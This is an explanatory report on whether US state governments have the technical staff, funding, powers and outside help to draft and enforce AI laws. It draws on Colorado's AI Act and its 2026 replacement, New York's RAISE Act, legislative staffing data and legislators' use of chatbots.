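# Technical Capacity in US State Governments for Writing and Enforcing AI Laws

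## What governing AI requires of a state government

State governments write most of the US law that deals specifically with artificial intelligence. Congress has passed narrow measures, such as the 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes online platforms remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours, but no general AI statute. States have gone much further, even after a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws in court. According to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025), some have made it a crime to generate sexual images of people without their consent, and others restrict how insurers use AI to decide healthcare claims. California requires the largest AI developers to explain how they would prevent a catastrophe.

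Each state has its own legislature, governor, agencies and courts. Legislators write statutes, often in sessions that last only a few months and with few technical staff to advise them. Agencies add detailed rules. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, elected in most states, investigates companies and sues them. Judges decide what the statute means and whether someone broke it. All of these people need some grasp of the technology, though they need to know different things. The question is whether state governments have that knowledge, or can get it, while the technology keeps changing.

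### One bill, from sponsor to judgment

In a hypothetical case, a state senator hears from constituents whom landlords turned away because software gave them low scores. She wants a bill that would require landlords to tell applicants when software scores them, and require the companies that sell the software to test it every year for racial discrimination.

She first has to work out what went wrong. The software may rely on inaccurate eviction records, or it may penalize something more common in one racial group than another. Or the score may be sound, but the landlord may have set an unreasonable cutoff. Each problem calls for a different law.

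Lawyers in the legislature's drafting office turn proposals into statutory language, which for an AI bill means defining the software it covers. A broad definition of "automated decision system" could include a spreadsheet that divides rent by income, while a narrow one could fail to cover a product released next year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) describes continuing divergence among states over how to define artificial intelligence, chatbots, and the most advanced "frontier" models.

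The bill then goes to a committee. A vendor testifies that it cannot test for racial bias because it never collects applicants' race. A statistician replies that analysts can estimate race from names and addresses. These estimates work but contain errors, so the committee must decide whether they are accurate enough for the test to be useful.

Before legislators vote on an AI bill, budget analysts prepare a fiscal note, an official estimate of the bill's cost and staffing needs. They have to guess how many companies will file test reports, how long each report will take to read, and whether the reader must be a data scientist. If they assume that existing lawyers can do the work, the state may have nobody who can understand the reports when the law takes effect.

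The governor can sign the bill, veto it or bargain over it. Opponents will probably tell her that the testing requirement is technically unworkable, and her office needs a way to check this. Bargaining at this stage can rewrite a law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a statute on frontier models, on condition that legislators amend it to closely match California's (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*).

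Once the bill is law, an agency or the attorney general may write rules that fill in its details. A requirement to "test for discrimination," for example, is too vague to follow until a rule specifies the test. The test could compare racial groups by their approval rates, or by how often the software wrongly rejects people who would have paid their rent. The same software can pass one test and fail the other.

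When a tenant complains, the attorney general's office can send the vendor a civil investigative demand, an order to produce documents and answers before any lawsuit. Investigators would learn little from the source code alone. They also need to know to ask for the data behind the score, the records of individual decisions, and the version of the software that was running on the day of the refusal, which the vendor may since have replaced.

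If the state sues, its expert has to separate the effect of the score from the effects of income and credit history, and the company will hire its own expert to dispute the analysis. The company may also challenge the statute itself. The National Retail Federation, for example, argued that a New York law violates the First Amendment by making sellers disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price. A judge decides whether the state's statistical method is reliable enough to admit as evidence. If the state wins, the judge must write an order that the company can carry out and that someone can check.

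On average, fewer than 15 percent of the bills that state lawmakers introduce become law, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* by the tracking firm MultiState.

### Technical capacity

Technical capacity means the people, money, legal powers and outside help that let a government body understand and test the technology it regulates. The people are mainly technologists, meaning engineers, data scientists or security specialists who examine technical evidence for a public body. The money pays for them and for computing, software and expert witnesses. Legal powers let officials obtain information that companies would rather keep private. Outside help comes from universities, auditors, advisory committees, other states and sometimes the AI industry.

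A state can have one of these and lack another, because different institutions supply them. In North Carolina, for example, the executive branch can set up AI oversight teams and inventories of the AI systems that agencies use, but only the legislature can create enforcement powers or let injured people sue. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study that draws on interviews with people involved in the state's AI policy, reported that two bills with enforcement provisions were still in committee. Staffing was a separate constraint. One interviewee said that the people carrying out the state's commitments were overwhelmed, and that officials had paced some commitments to the staff available.

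A state can also have strong legal powers but lack technical staff. Legislators can widen an attorney general's investigative powers in a single vote, as Texas did in its 2025 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, but the vote does not add staff. An office without a technologist can collect thousands of pages about a model and still miss the most important one.

Even with funding, states cannot quickly build a staff of AI experts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues for giving private bodies a larger role in AI oversight, cites fixed government pay scales and slow hiring as obstacles, along with debts that make it hard for many states to fund new programs. It also acknowledges that the national AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States have, by most accounts, hired well. Governments can therefore recruit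 AI experts, but it is less clear that an ordinary state agency, without a national institute's prestige, can do the same. According to the Federation of American Scientists, states are taking on large implementation tasks without the AI expertise that federal agencies and big private employers usually have.

Of the things a state needs to govern AI, outside help is the easiest to arrange, at least for drafting laws. *Regulating AI* (2026) counted 31 states that had assigned a committee to study AI and recommend policy. These committees mainly convene people and publish reports, which helps legislators develop bills but is much less useful to investigators examining a vendor's database.

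The European Union has a dedicated AI Office to enforce its AI Act. Even so, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI developers doubted that the EU had the resources to enforce its rules effectively.

### Four families of law

Four kinds of statute supply most of the evidence on how states cope.

Privacy laws govern how companies collect and use personal data. Twenty states have comprehensive ones in effect, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Many of these laws apply to AI because they limit "profiling", which often means automated decision-making, according to MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*. Many also let consumers opt out of or question automated decisions that have legal consequences. California's privacy agency has written regulations on such decisions. Enforcing these laws can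 require state officials to examine a company's data systems.

Algorithmic accountability laws require notice, testing or impact assessment when software helps decide about jobs, credit, housing or similar matters. The imaginary tenant-screening bill is an example. Colorado passed the broadest such law in 2024, requiring risk management programs, impact assessments and a duty of care, and then postponed it. A federal lawsuit challenged the law, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a court paused enforcement. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that centers on notice and disclosure and takes effect in January 2027 (Engine, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026, written for a startup advocacy group). Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination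 this year (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). However, New York's Senate passed a bill in June modeled on Colorado's original law.

Deepfake laws cover realistic images, video or recordings of a person made or altered with AI. They are by far the most common kind of AI law, accounting for 67 of the 144 that states enacted in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Most punish the person who makes or spreads the material, so the technical work resembles a criminal investigation into whether an image is synthetic and who produced it. Some also apply to companies. Texas, for example, requires apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to take them down within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

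Frontier AI laws cover the companies that train the most capable models. California and New York passed the first two in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. All three require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, called safety frameworks, and to report serious incidents to the state. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits starting in 2028. Connecticut adopted one part of this approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. These laws involve the hardest technical material and the fewest companies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends their emphasis on transparency, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

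### How many laws

*More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives the usual summary of 2025, which is that there were more than 1,000 AI bills and 38 states enacted roughly 100 of them. Other counts of the laws enacted that year range from 20 to 159.

| Source | What it covers | Bills in 2025 | Laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen | AI laws, with 37 data center laws counted separately | not given | 159 in 46 states |
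| MultiState | Anything related to AI, including study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition | 1,208 in 50 states | 145 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | AI bills in state legislatures | more than 1,000 | roughly 100 in 38 states |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills likely to create direct duties for private AI developers and users | 210 in 42 states | 20, including some awaiting a governor's signature |

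Most of the spread in these totals comes from differences in definition. The Future of Privacy Forum leaves out criminal statutes and laws on elections, housing and public education, and so excludes most deepfake laws. Definitions can also change the total for a single state. CAID (2026), which runs a tracker of state AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado from 2021 to early 2026, but only 38 have AI as their main subject, and 13 of those 38 became law.

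The date of a count also matters. The figure of 38 states and about 100 measures matches the July 2025 update from the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association of state lawmakers, as cited in *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), and states kept passing laws until December. In New York and several other states, members of each chamber introduce twin versions of one proposal, so two bills may produce a single law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) merges New York's twins in its list of enacted laws but lists them separately among introductions, which makes the success rate look lower than it is.

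Bill counts for 2026 again differ widely. Engine reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states, while Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* gives 1,346 in 48. The count of 48 states must include something beyond this year's regular sessions, because four legislatures (Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota) hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

Brennen's count of enacted laws, the most reliable one, shows that 29 states enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by July 1, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The number of states fell partly because Texas, Montana and Nevada, which all passed AI laws in 2025, had no regular session in 2026. The 2026 total has grown since July, as California enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones,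 2026), a release from a technology trade association.

The total number of AI laws overstates the demand on states' technical capacity in one way. Of the 144 laws MultiState counted for 2025, only 28 placed specific duties on private companies that build or use AI. Another 22 bound only government bodies, and 27 imposed no duties at all. Nationwide, then, a few dozen new statutes a year might require an attorney general's office to examine a company's AI system, and any one state has far fewer. But enforcing even one of them may take more expertise than the office has.

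### What "keeping up" could mean

People who argue over whether states can keep up with AI often have different things in mind. One is whether legislators, investigators and judges understand the technology well enough to describe a system accurately and tell a good technical argument from a bad one. The definitions in statutes and the questions investigators ask offer some evidence of this.

Governing AI also requires a state to act in time. States can pass laws very quickly. *The AI Governance Watch April 2026* (2026), from the legislation-tracking company Plural, counted 19 new AI laws in two weeks as the shorter legislative sessions ended in March. Putting a law into effect can take much longer. Colorado acted early, passing its law in 2024, but no version of it will apply until January 2027. Much of that delay came from politics and litigation, so more engineers on the state payroll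 would not have removed it.

The last requirement is detecting violations, which has the weakest data. Troutman Pepper Locke's *State Attorney General Enforcement* (2026) drew on 307 enforcement activities in privacy, cybersecurity and AI through April 2026. That total mixes lawsuits and settlements with published guidance and statements of priorities, and no one knows how many violations went unnoticed. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa observe that states have tended to regulate where enforcement looks feasible, as with deepfakes and fraud. A good enforcement record on those laws would therefore be weak evidence of how the same offices would handle a frontier model.

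## Where legislators get technical knowledge

Few state legislators can judge a technical claim about AI from their own training. Only about 4 percent have a background in science, engineering or health care, according to *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by people who help run a national network of science advisers for legislatures. More than a fifth of state legislators are typically new after an even-year election, so departing members take much of what a legislature has learned about AI with them. Legislators therefore depend on staff, advisory groups, lobbyists and, increasingly, chatbots, all of which reflect particular interests.

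### Staff

Personal staff work for one legislator. They prepare her for hearings, meet lobbyists on her behalf, and usually want her bills to pass. Committee staff analyze every bill that comes before their committee, which gives them more practice with a subject like AI. In many states, however, they answer to the committee's chair.

Nonpartisan offices serve the whole legislature. Their lawyers draft bills, and their researchers write neutral memos. In January 2026, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* showed that bills on AI and health rose from 15 nationwide in 2023 to 168 in 2025. Legislators can learn from such a memo what other states have proposed, but they need a different kind of expert to find out whether a hospital's diagnostic software works as advertised.

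The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counts legislative staff every few years. Its 2021 census found more than 33,000 in the states, the District of Columbia and the territories, nearly a quarter of them in the three largest legislatures. The total peaked in 1996. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), which uses older survey data. The last column comes from *The State of State Legislatures*, an analysis of more recent NCSL data by the advocacy group State Innovation Exchange.

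| Type of legislature | States | Legislators' working time, as a share of a full-time job (2014) | Average total staff (2015) | Staff per legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 10 | 84% | 1,250 | 7.9 |
| Hybrid | 26 | 74% | 469 | 4.6 |
| Part-time | 14 | 57% | 160 | 1.7 |

The average member of Congress has 36.7 staff, by State Innovation Exchange's count.

California and South Dakota are near opposite ends of this range. California's legislature had between 2,000 and 3,000 staff in NCSL's 2021 census, or roughly 17 to 25 for each of its 120 members. Its sessions last 8.5 months on average, according to Pew Research Center. A California senator can assign an aide to an AI bill for most of a year, and committee staff will write their own analysis of it.

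South Dakota's legislators meet for up to 40 days a year and have roughly 60 staff to help with research and drafting, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). That is just over one staff member for every two legislators. NCSL's *Permanent Staff* lists 55 year-round employees in 2009, so the number seems to have barely changed. South Dakota gives its legislators no allowance for an office or staff, while each Texas senator gets $41,000 a month for staff salaries and travel, according to NCSL (2021). South Dakota's legislators report spending the equivalent of more than a third of a full-time job on legislative work, the least of any state, according to slides by the political scientist Peverill Squire (2017).

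A legislature can have a large staff but short sessions. Florida's legislature employs 1,000 to 2,000 staff, but its sessions average about two months. Staff can study AI for the rest of the year, but legislators have only a few weeks to question witnesses and negotiate amendments.

These figures don't measure how many staff understand software, because they count everyone who works for a legislature. A large office can consist entirely of lawyers and policy generalists. Small legislatures know they lack specialists. Roger Hanshaw, speaker of West Virginia's House of Delegates, said that voters are often surprised to learn that his legislature, with fewer than 350 staff for 134 members, has no experts on subjects such as virology or radioactive material.

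### Task forces

A legislature without its own experts can consult outside ones, as most states have done through committees on AI. These committees, often called task forces, usually include legislators, agency officials, professors, and company representatives.

In *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies* (2026), Shelby Rowell of the Kansas Health Institute, a nonpartisan research organization, compares 16 measures from 2025 that would create AI advisory bodies in 13 states and territories. Most of the bodies would last 12 to 24 months, and the longest would last four years. None would have the power to write or enforce rules.

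Rowell's comparison shows how legislators design these bodies, but several of the 16 measures never became law, including those in Texas, Kentucky and Virginia. The comparison also cannot show whether members learned anything or whether better bills followed. The short terms suggest a problem, because a task force that disbands after 18 months cannot advise on the models that companies release the year after. In Kansas, an informal group of legislators, officials, academics and companies already meets, but a bill to create a task force by statute died in committee in 2026.

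Task force reports are better evidence of what their members learned. *Regulating AI* reviews 18 reports published between 2020 and 2025, all that could be found. It scores how deeply each one discusses the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, such as health and education. The reports consistently gave more attention to benefits. The paper also compares them with a database of academic work on AI risks. Nearly half of the academic sources discussed AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but none of the 18 reports did.

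Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself. The database collects work that sets out to classify AI risks, while some task forces had narrower assignments, such as Wisconsin's, which studied AI and the workforce. Still, legislators who relied on these reports to prepare for a vote on a frontier AI bill would have found little on the severe risks that such bills address. Many of the recommendations were also vague, and several reports mainly called for more study.

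State task forces got much of their technical knowledge from industry. New Jersey's drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from companies, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's heard from Microsoft and Google. Companies often know their own systems best, so a task force that excluded them would learn less. But few task forces included labor unions or community groups, whose members could have described how the systems' failures affect people.

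### Which states pass AI bills

The most direct study of whether states with more expertise pass more AI bills is *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. It examined 386 bills from all 50 states, with data through October 20, 2025. Bills on how government itself manages AI passed most often, at 39 percent (44 of 114). Only 15.5 percent of bills on transparency and trust passed, and the rate was lower still for bills to protect individuals.

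The researchers then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions shared by states with the same outcome. They considered income, poverty, workforce skills, the business environment, the governor's party and the voters' usual party. A weak business environment was the condition most strongly linked to bills not passing, followed by a workforce with few advanced skills. Denford and colleagues suggest that legislators in such states have fewer local experts to consult and so have more trouble assessing risks and refining a bill.

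But they also found that highly educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates. They attribute this to more ambitious and technically demanding bills, which attract more scrutiny. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tests neither. None of its six conditions measures a feature of the legislature, such as staff size, session length or access to scientists. Its "not passed" group also combines bills that failed with bills that were still pending.

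Whether a bill passes is a poor measure of a legislature's technical capacity. Legislators may reject a bill because they understand it well, or unanimously pass one they don't.

### Scientists in the statehouse

Science fellowships place researchers, usually with doctorates, in government for about a year. By early 2025, seven states had such programs serving their legislatures: California, Connecticut, Idaho, Missouri, New Jersey, New York and West Virginia. Some fellows join the staff of a legislator or committee. Missouri's fellows answer research requests instead, according to NCSL's *State Science Policy Fellowship Programs* (2024).

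California has the oldest program, started in 2009 with foundation money by the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that the legislature requested in 1988. Some legislators initially said they did not want scientists telling them what to do, according to *15 Years of California's Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* (Alberts, Brady and colleagues, 2025). The program at first selected fellows for their academic records, then found that a legislative office needs people who can work quickly with little information, cover topics outside their field and accept that someone else makes the decision. It now ranks scientific ability last among its five selection criteria.

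By 2025 the program had trained 172 fellows, and about 36 percent of its alumni worked in California state government. A full class has 15 or more fellows, divided between the legislature and the executive branch. A $30 million endowment, completed in 2023 with state money, pays for up to 10 fellows a year, or $3 million for each permanent position. Alberts and colleagues say the state could afford it because it had a budget surplus. For its 2026 class, CCST listed AI and cybersecurity among the areas in which fellows would work.

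The main evidence that fellows improve legislation comes from a survey after the program's first decade. Of 67 former fellows, 89 percent said their office had changed course after they pointed out an incorrect technical interpretation, and 56 percent said this happened weekly or monthly. The fellows were reporting their own influence, and the survey did not compare their offices with similar ones that had no fellow. Outside consultants also interviewed legislative staff. Former state senator Sam Blakeslee said fellows can recognize when lobbyists are misusing poor science, which is much of what a legislator needs from them on AI.

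Other programs are smaller. New York's second group had six fellows, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Second cohort of Science Policy Fellows will serve in key advisory roles*, and New Jersey's 2025–26 group had seven, according to Rutgers University's *Eagleton Science Fellows to Help New Jersey Officials Develop Evidence-Based Public Policy*. Groups of this size have to cover energy, public health and every other technical subject as well as AI. NCSL has given nine states planning grants of $100,000 each to explore or develop their own programs, but the states must raise the money to run them.

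Universities can also help legislators without placing anyone in their offices. West Virginia University's *Science and Technology Notes* are free one-page summaries of the research on policy questions, written at legislators' request. They are peer-reviewed, make no recommendations and avoid policies that affect the university. Avoiding those policies addresses the university's most obvious conflict of interest, but professors who study AI may also have funding from AI companies.

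### Lobbyists, advocates and borrowed text

Lobbyists are often the easiest experts to reach, especially in a short session. Whitley and Owen (2022), who helped build Missouri's fellowship, cite a 2019 survey in which state legislators named colleagues and lobbyists among their main sources of information. A company lobbyist can explain how a product works, arrange a meeting with its engineers and point out a requirement that nobody could meet. But the company may prefer a weaker law, and a legislator without technical staff may not be able to tell whether a requirement is impossible or just expensive.

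Lobbyists sometimes supply the bill itself. In November 2021 Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted the bill that became Virginia's consumer privacy law that year. Amazon said the article, which also covered its lobbying in other states, had a flawed premise and relied on early, incomplete drafts of documents. Several other states later used Virginia's law as a model.

Advocacy groups write bills too. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and organizing support. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for measures against catastrophic AI risks, cosponsored SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Advocates often know more about AI's harms than companies do, or at least have more reason to talk about them, but like companies, they choose which evidence to show legislators.

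Legislators also borrow from one another. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with corporate funding, convened a working group on AI policy with lawmakers from dozens of states, which Connecticut State Senator James Maroney helped lead. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination closely resembled a bill Maroney sponsored in Connecticut that failed the same year. NCSL gives legislators a more neutral place to share information. Its staff briefed a Vermont House committee on other states' AI laws in May 2025 (Canada 2025, *AI Regulation and AI Government Use*, slides).

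Borrowing lets a small legislature benefit from technical work it could not afford. It also spreads mistakes, and a legislator may not be able to explain or defend language that someone else negotiated. Researchers can measure borrowing by searching documents for identical phrases. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) did this for state advice to schools and gives an example of copying that involves West Virginia, Utah and a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. Shared phrases alone cannot show who copied whom, so proving that a company wrote a particular clause in an AI bill would also require drafts, emails or testimony from the people involved.

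### Chatbots

AI itself has become a source of technical advice. NCSL surveys found that 44 percent of legislative staff used AI for work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024. The share of offices with a formal policy on AI use rose only from 20 to 23.5 percent, McNally reports in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter from the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation. Will Clark of NCSL thinks actual use is higher because some staff may not admit to it.

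Arizona State Representative Alexander Kolodin, a Republican, struggled with the technical terms while drafting a bill on election deepfakes. He told NBC News in 2024 that he asked ChatGPT to define a deepfake and used its answer in the bill, which the governor signed that May. This gave him usable language without an engineer or a lobbyist. But someone who needs to ask for a technical definition is poorly placed to judge the answer, and this problem applies to most uses of chatbots in drafting.

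Legislators in small states have the most to gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes how South Dakota state senator Amber Hulse had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. She used AI summaries to work out where to look, and her research helped a colleague amend his bill. Few part-time legislators have ever had an aide who could check lobbyists' claims during a hearing. Vermont representative Monique Priestley told The Economist that she uses AI to do this and has caught some lobbyists lying.

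Errors in AI answers can be hard to spot. John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative issue, and it cited a state law that does not exist. When he objected, the tool attributed the law to North Dakota, but it did not exist there either. McCullough caught the mistake because his office maintains the state's code.

Representative Kent Roe of South Dakota, who runs all his draft bills through the chatbot Grok, guards against errors by asking the same question many times. If nine answers in ten are similar, he takes it as a sign that the tool is working. Repetition can expose a random error, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. A lawyer who checks the statute is a better safeguard, and in South Dakota the council's legal staff review every bill before it is introduced.

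That review works only if the staff have time for it. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) reports that AI-generated proposals, many full of errors, are straining the lawyers who draft bills for the House. By one count, requests for legislation in 2025 were up 72 percent on the same period in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying'*, but that figure alone does not show how much of the increase came from AI. A state with only a few drafting lawyers could have the same trouble with far fewer bills.

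Idaho's Legislative Services Office issued guidance in April 2026 that explains how language models work and forbids staff from entering confidential information into public AI tools. In its example of preparing a budget summary, staff finish by leaving ChatGPT and checking every figure by hand.

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect AI to help legislators write more complex statutes, which would leave the executive branch less to decide. A law on AI could, for example, specify a test for discrimination instead of leaving it to an agency. The legislature would need to get the technical details right before the vote, and correcting a mistake would take another bill.

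## Turning AI concepts into legal definitions

Technical advice matters most when drafters write a bill's definitions, because these determine which companies have duties under the law. An agency can later explain how to test a system for bias, but it generally cannot extend the law to a system that the definitions leave out. If the definitions are too broad, thousands of businesses may have to ask a lawyer whether their ordinary software counts as AI, and some of them will lobby for repeal.

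### Five ways to define coverage

A law can define the software it covers by how the software works. Drafters might name machine learning, for example, or any system that "infers" its outputs from data. But a definition based on inference may miss a formula that an analyst wrote by hand, even though a landlord using that formula can reject as many rental applicants as one using a trained model. Definitions that name particular techniques also become outdated quickly, and a vendor can argue that its product uses a different technique.

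Defining coverage by use avoids much of this. A law on software that helps decide who gets a job will still make sense in twenty years, even if the software changes. The difficulty is deciding how much the software must contribute to a decision for the law to apply. If the law covers only fully automated decisions, an employer can avoid it by having someone click "approve" on every recommendation. General-purpose models have no single use, so their developers may not know that a customer is using one for hiring.

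Laws on frontier models usually start with computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and officials don't need to judge what the model can do. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training computation. One is knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Another is to let a model compute for longer when it answers a question, which doesn't count toward a training threshold.

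Revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, and a state can check a company's revenue in its accounts. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale could train a very capable model while having almost no revenue.

A law can also define what it covers by the harm caused, as most deepfake laws do. These laws stay useful as technology changes because they depend little on which tool was used. A prosecutor can apply such a law after the harm has happened, but a developer has to predict the harm. For example, New York's frontier law defines catastrophic risk partly as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, but excludes information already public in "a substantially similar form." To apply that exception, someone has to know what is already online and judge whether a model that answers follow-up questions offers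 something substantially different.

### Colorado's AI Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) set its scope mainly by how a system is used. It defined an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, but most duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions were those that significantly affected a Coloradan's access to, or terms for, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

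Coverage therefore depended heavily on the meaning of "substantial factor." To qualify, a factor had to come from an AI system, assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The definition also included any AI-generated content about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. An employer who relied on a chatbot's summary of a cover letter might have been using a high-risk system.

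The act also exempted 18 technologies from the high-risk category, including calculators, databases and spreadsheets, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The list may have reassured businesses, but it changed almost nothing, because a technology that was not a substantial factor in such a decision was not high-risk anyway.

A separate exemption for systems intended to perform a "narrow procedural task" did have an effect, but the act never defined the phrase. Consumer Reports warned that the exemption could be a loophole, according to *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article by two clerks at the National Association of Attorneys General. A vendor could argue, for example, that sorting résumés by years of experience is a narrow procedural task.

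Other parts of the act were written with more technical care. Some systems keep learning after a company sells them, so their behavior changes without anyone rewriting the code. The act required a new impact assessment after a modification, but it did not count these changes as modifications if the company had planned for them in its first assessment and documented them.

Small wording changes also altered what someone would have to prove. The Colorado Senate's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as a use of AI that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful differential treatment or impact. The enacted version required the use to result in that treatment or impact. A developer can estimate a risk from test data before selling a product, but proving a result usually takes records of real decisions, which the developer's customers hold.

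Governor Jared Polis, who had founded internet companies in the 1990s, signed the act in May 2024 "with reservations." In his signing letter, he warned of a "complex compliance regime," according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). He was particularly concerned that the act covered disparate impact, meaning unequal results that nobody intended. He urged industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the act took effect in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Polis's administration had wanted a task force instead of a law, but the sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, went ahead with a bill that he had already narrowed from "a much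 broader scope of technologies."

Colorado legislators failed to agree in 2025 on changes to the state's AI Act. One bill would have limited algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing discrimination law and excluded people who offer AI systems with open model weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download, from the definition of a developer. A special session in August produced four competing amendments, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025), but the legislature only delayed the act's effective date to June 30, 2026. Cost was part of the dispute. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports that the state's budget director put the cost to the state alone at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, while Polis said it could reach $6 million.

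The replacement came out of a working group that Polis set up. Supporters testified that the work took six months and hundreds of hours, according to Reed Smith (2026). Legislators had much less time, because the sponsors introduced the 24-page bill on May 1, 2026, and the Senate gave final approval on May 12, the day before the session ended. The votes were 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

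The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces "artificial intelligence system" with "automated decision-making technology," which means technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The definition no longer requires software to infer anything, so a fixed scoring formula can count. The new term is broader in that respect, even though legislators narrowed the law as a whole.

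The law now uses "materially influence" instead of "substantial factor." The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, while the 2024 act required only that it could affect the outcome. An investigator might show that a score could change decisions by looking at how an employer configured the software. Showing that it did change them may require comparing decisions made with and without the score. The law makes this easier to show by listing ranking, scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome.

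Some exemptions now have a real effect. The law exempts spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models. It also exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarize, organize, translate or draft information for human review. A company that makes a component, such as a language model, is not a developer if someone builds the component into a hiring product without the company's knowledge. The law no longer covers decisions about legal services.

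The rewrite also removed some duties for companies, including impact assessments, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). According to the Legislative Council Staff's summary of the 2026 session, by Dhivahari Vivek, the new law gives consumers notice, a way to correct inaccurate data, and the chance to ask for human review of a bad outcome.

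### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Its duties applied to "large developers," which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

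The drafters defined the cost as that of the final training run only, priced at average US cloud rates when training began, "as reasonably assessed" by the developer. Using cloud rates prevented a company that owned its chips from claiming that its computing was nearly free. But the definition left out failed runs and earlier experiments, and the developer made the first estimate.

The two thresholds would also have diverged as computing prices fell. At 10²⁶ operations, $100 million is $1 per billion billion operations. If that price halved, a developer could perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching $100 million, so the amount of computing that triggered the law would have doubled without a vote. A fixed count of operations has the opposite problem, because more developers can afford to exceed it as prices fall.

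An early version of the bill in the New York State Senate counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, however little it cost to make. The June 2025 version counted a distilled model only if the computing for that model itself cost more than $5 million. The final version has no distillation clause, so a company could probably use distillation to make a highly capable model that doesn't meet the definition.

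Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted the act to match California's law, a goal that National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states."

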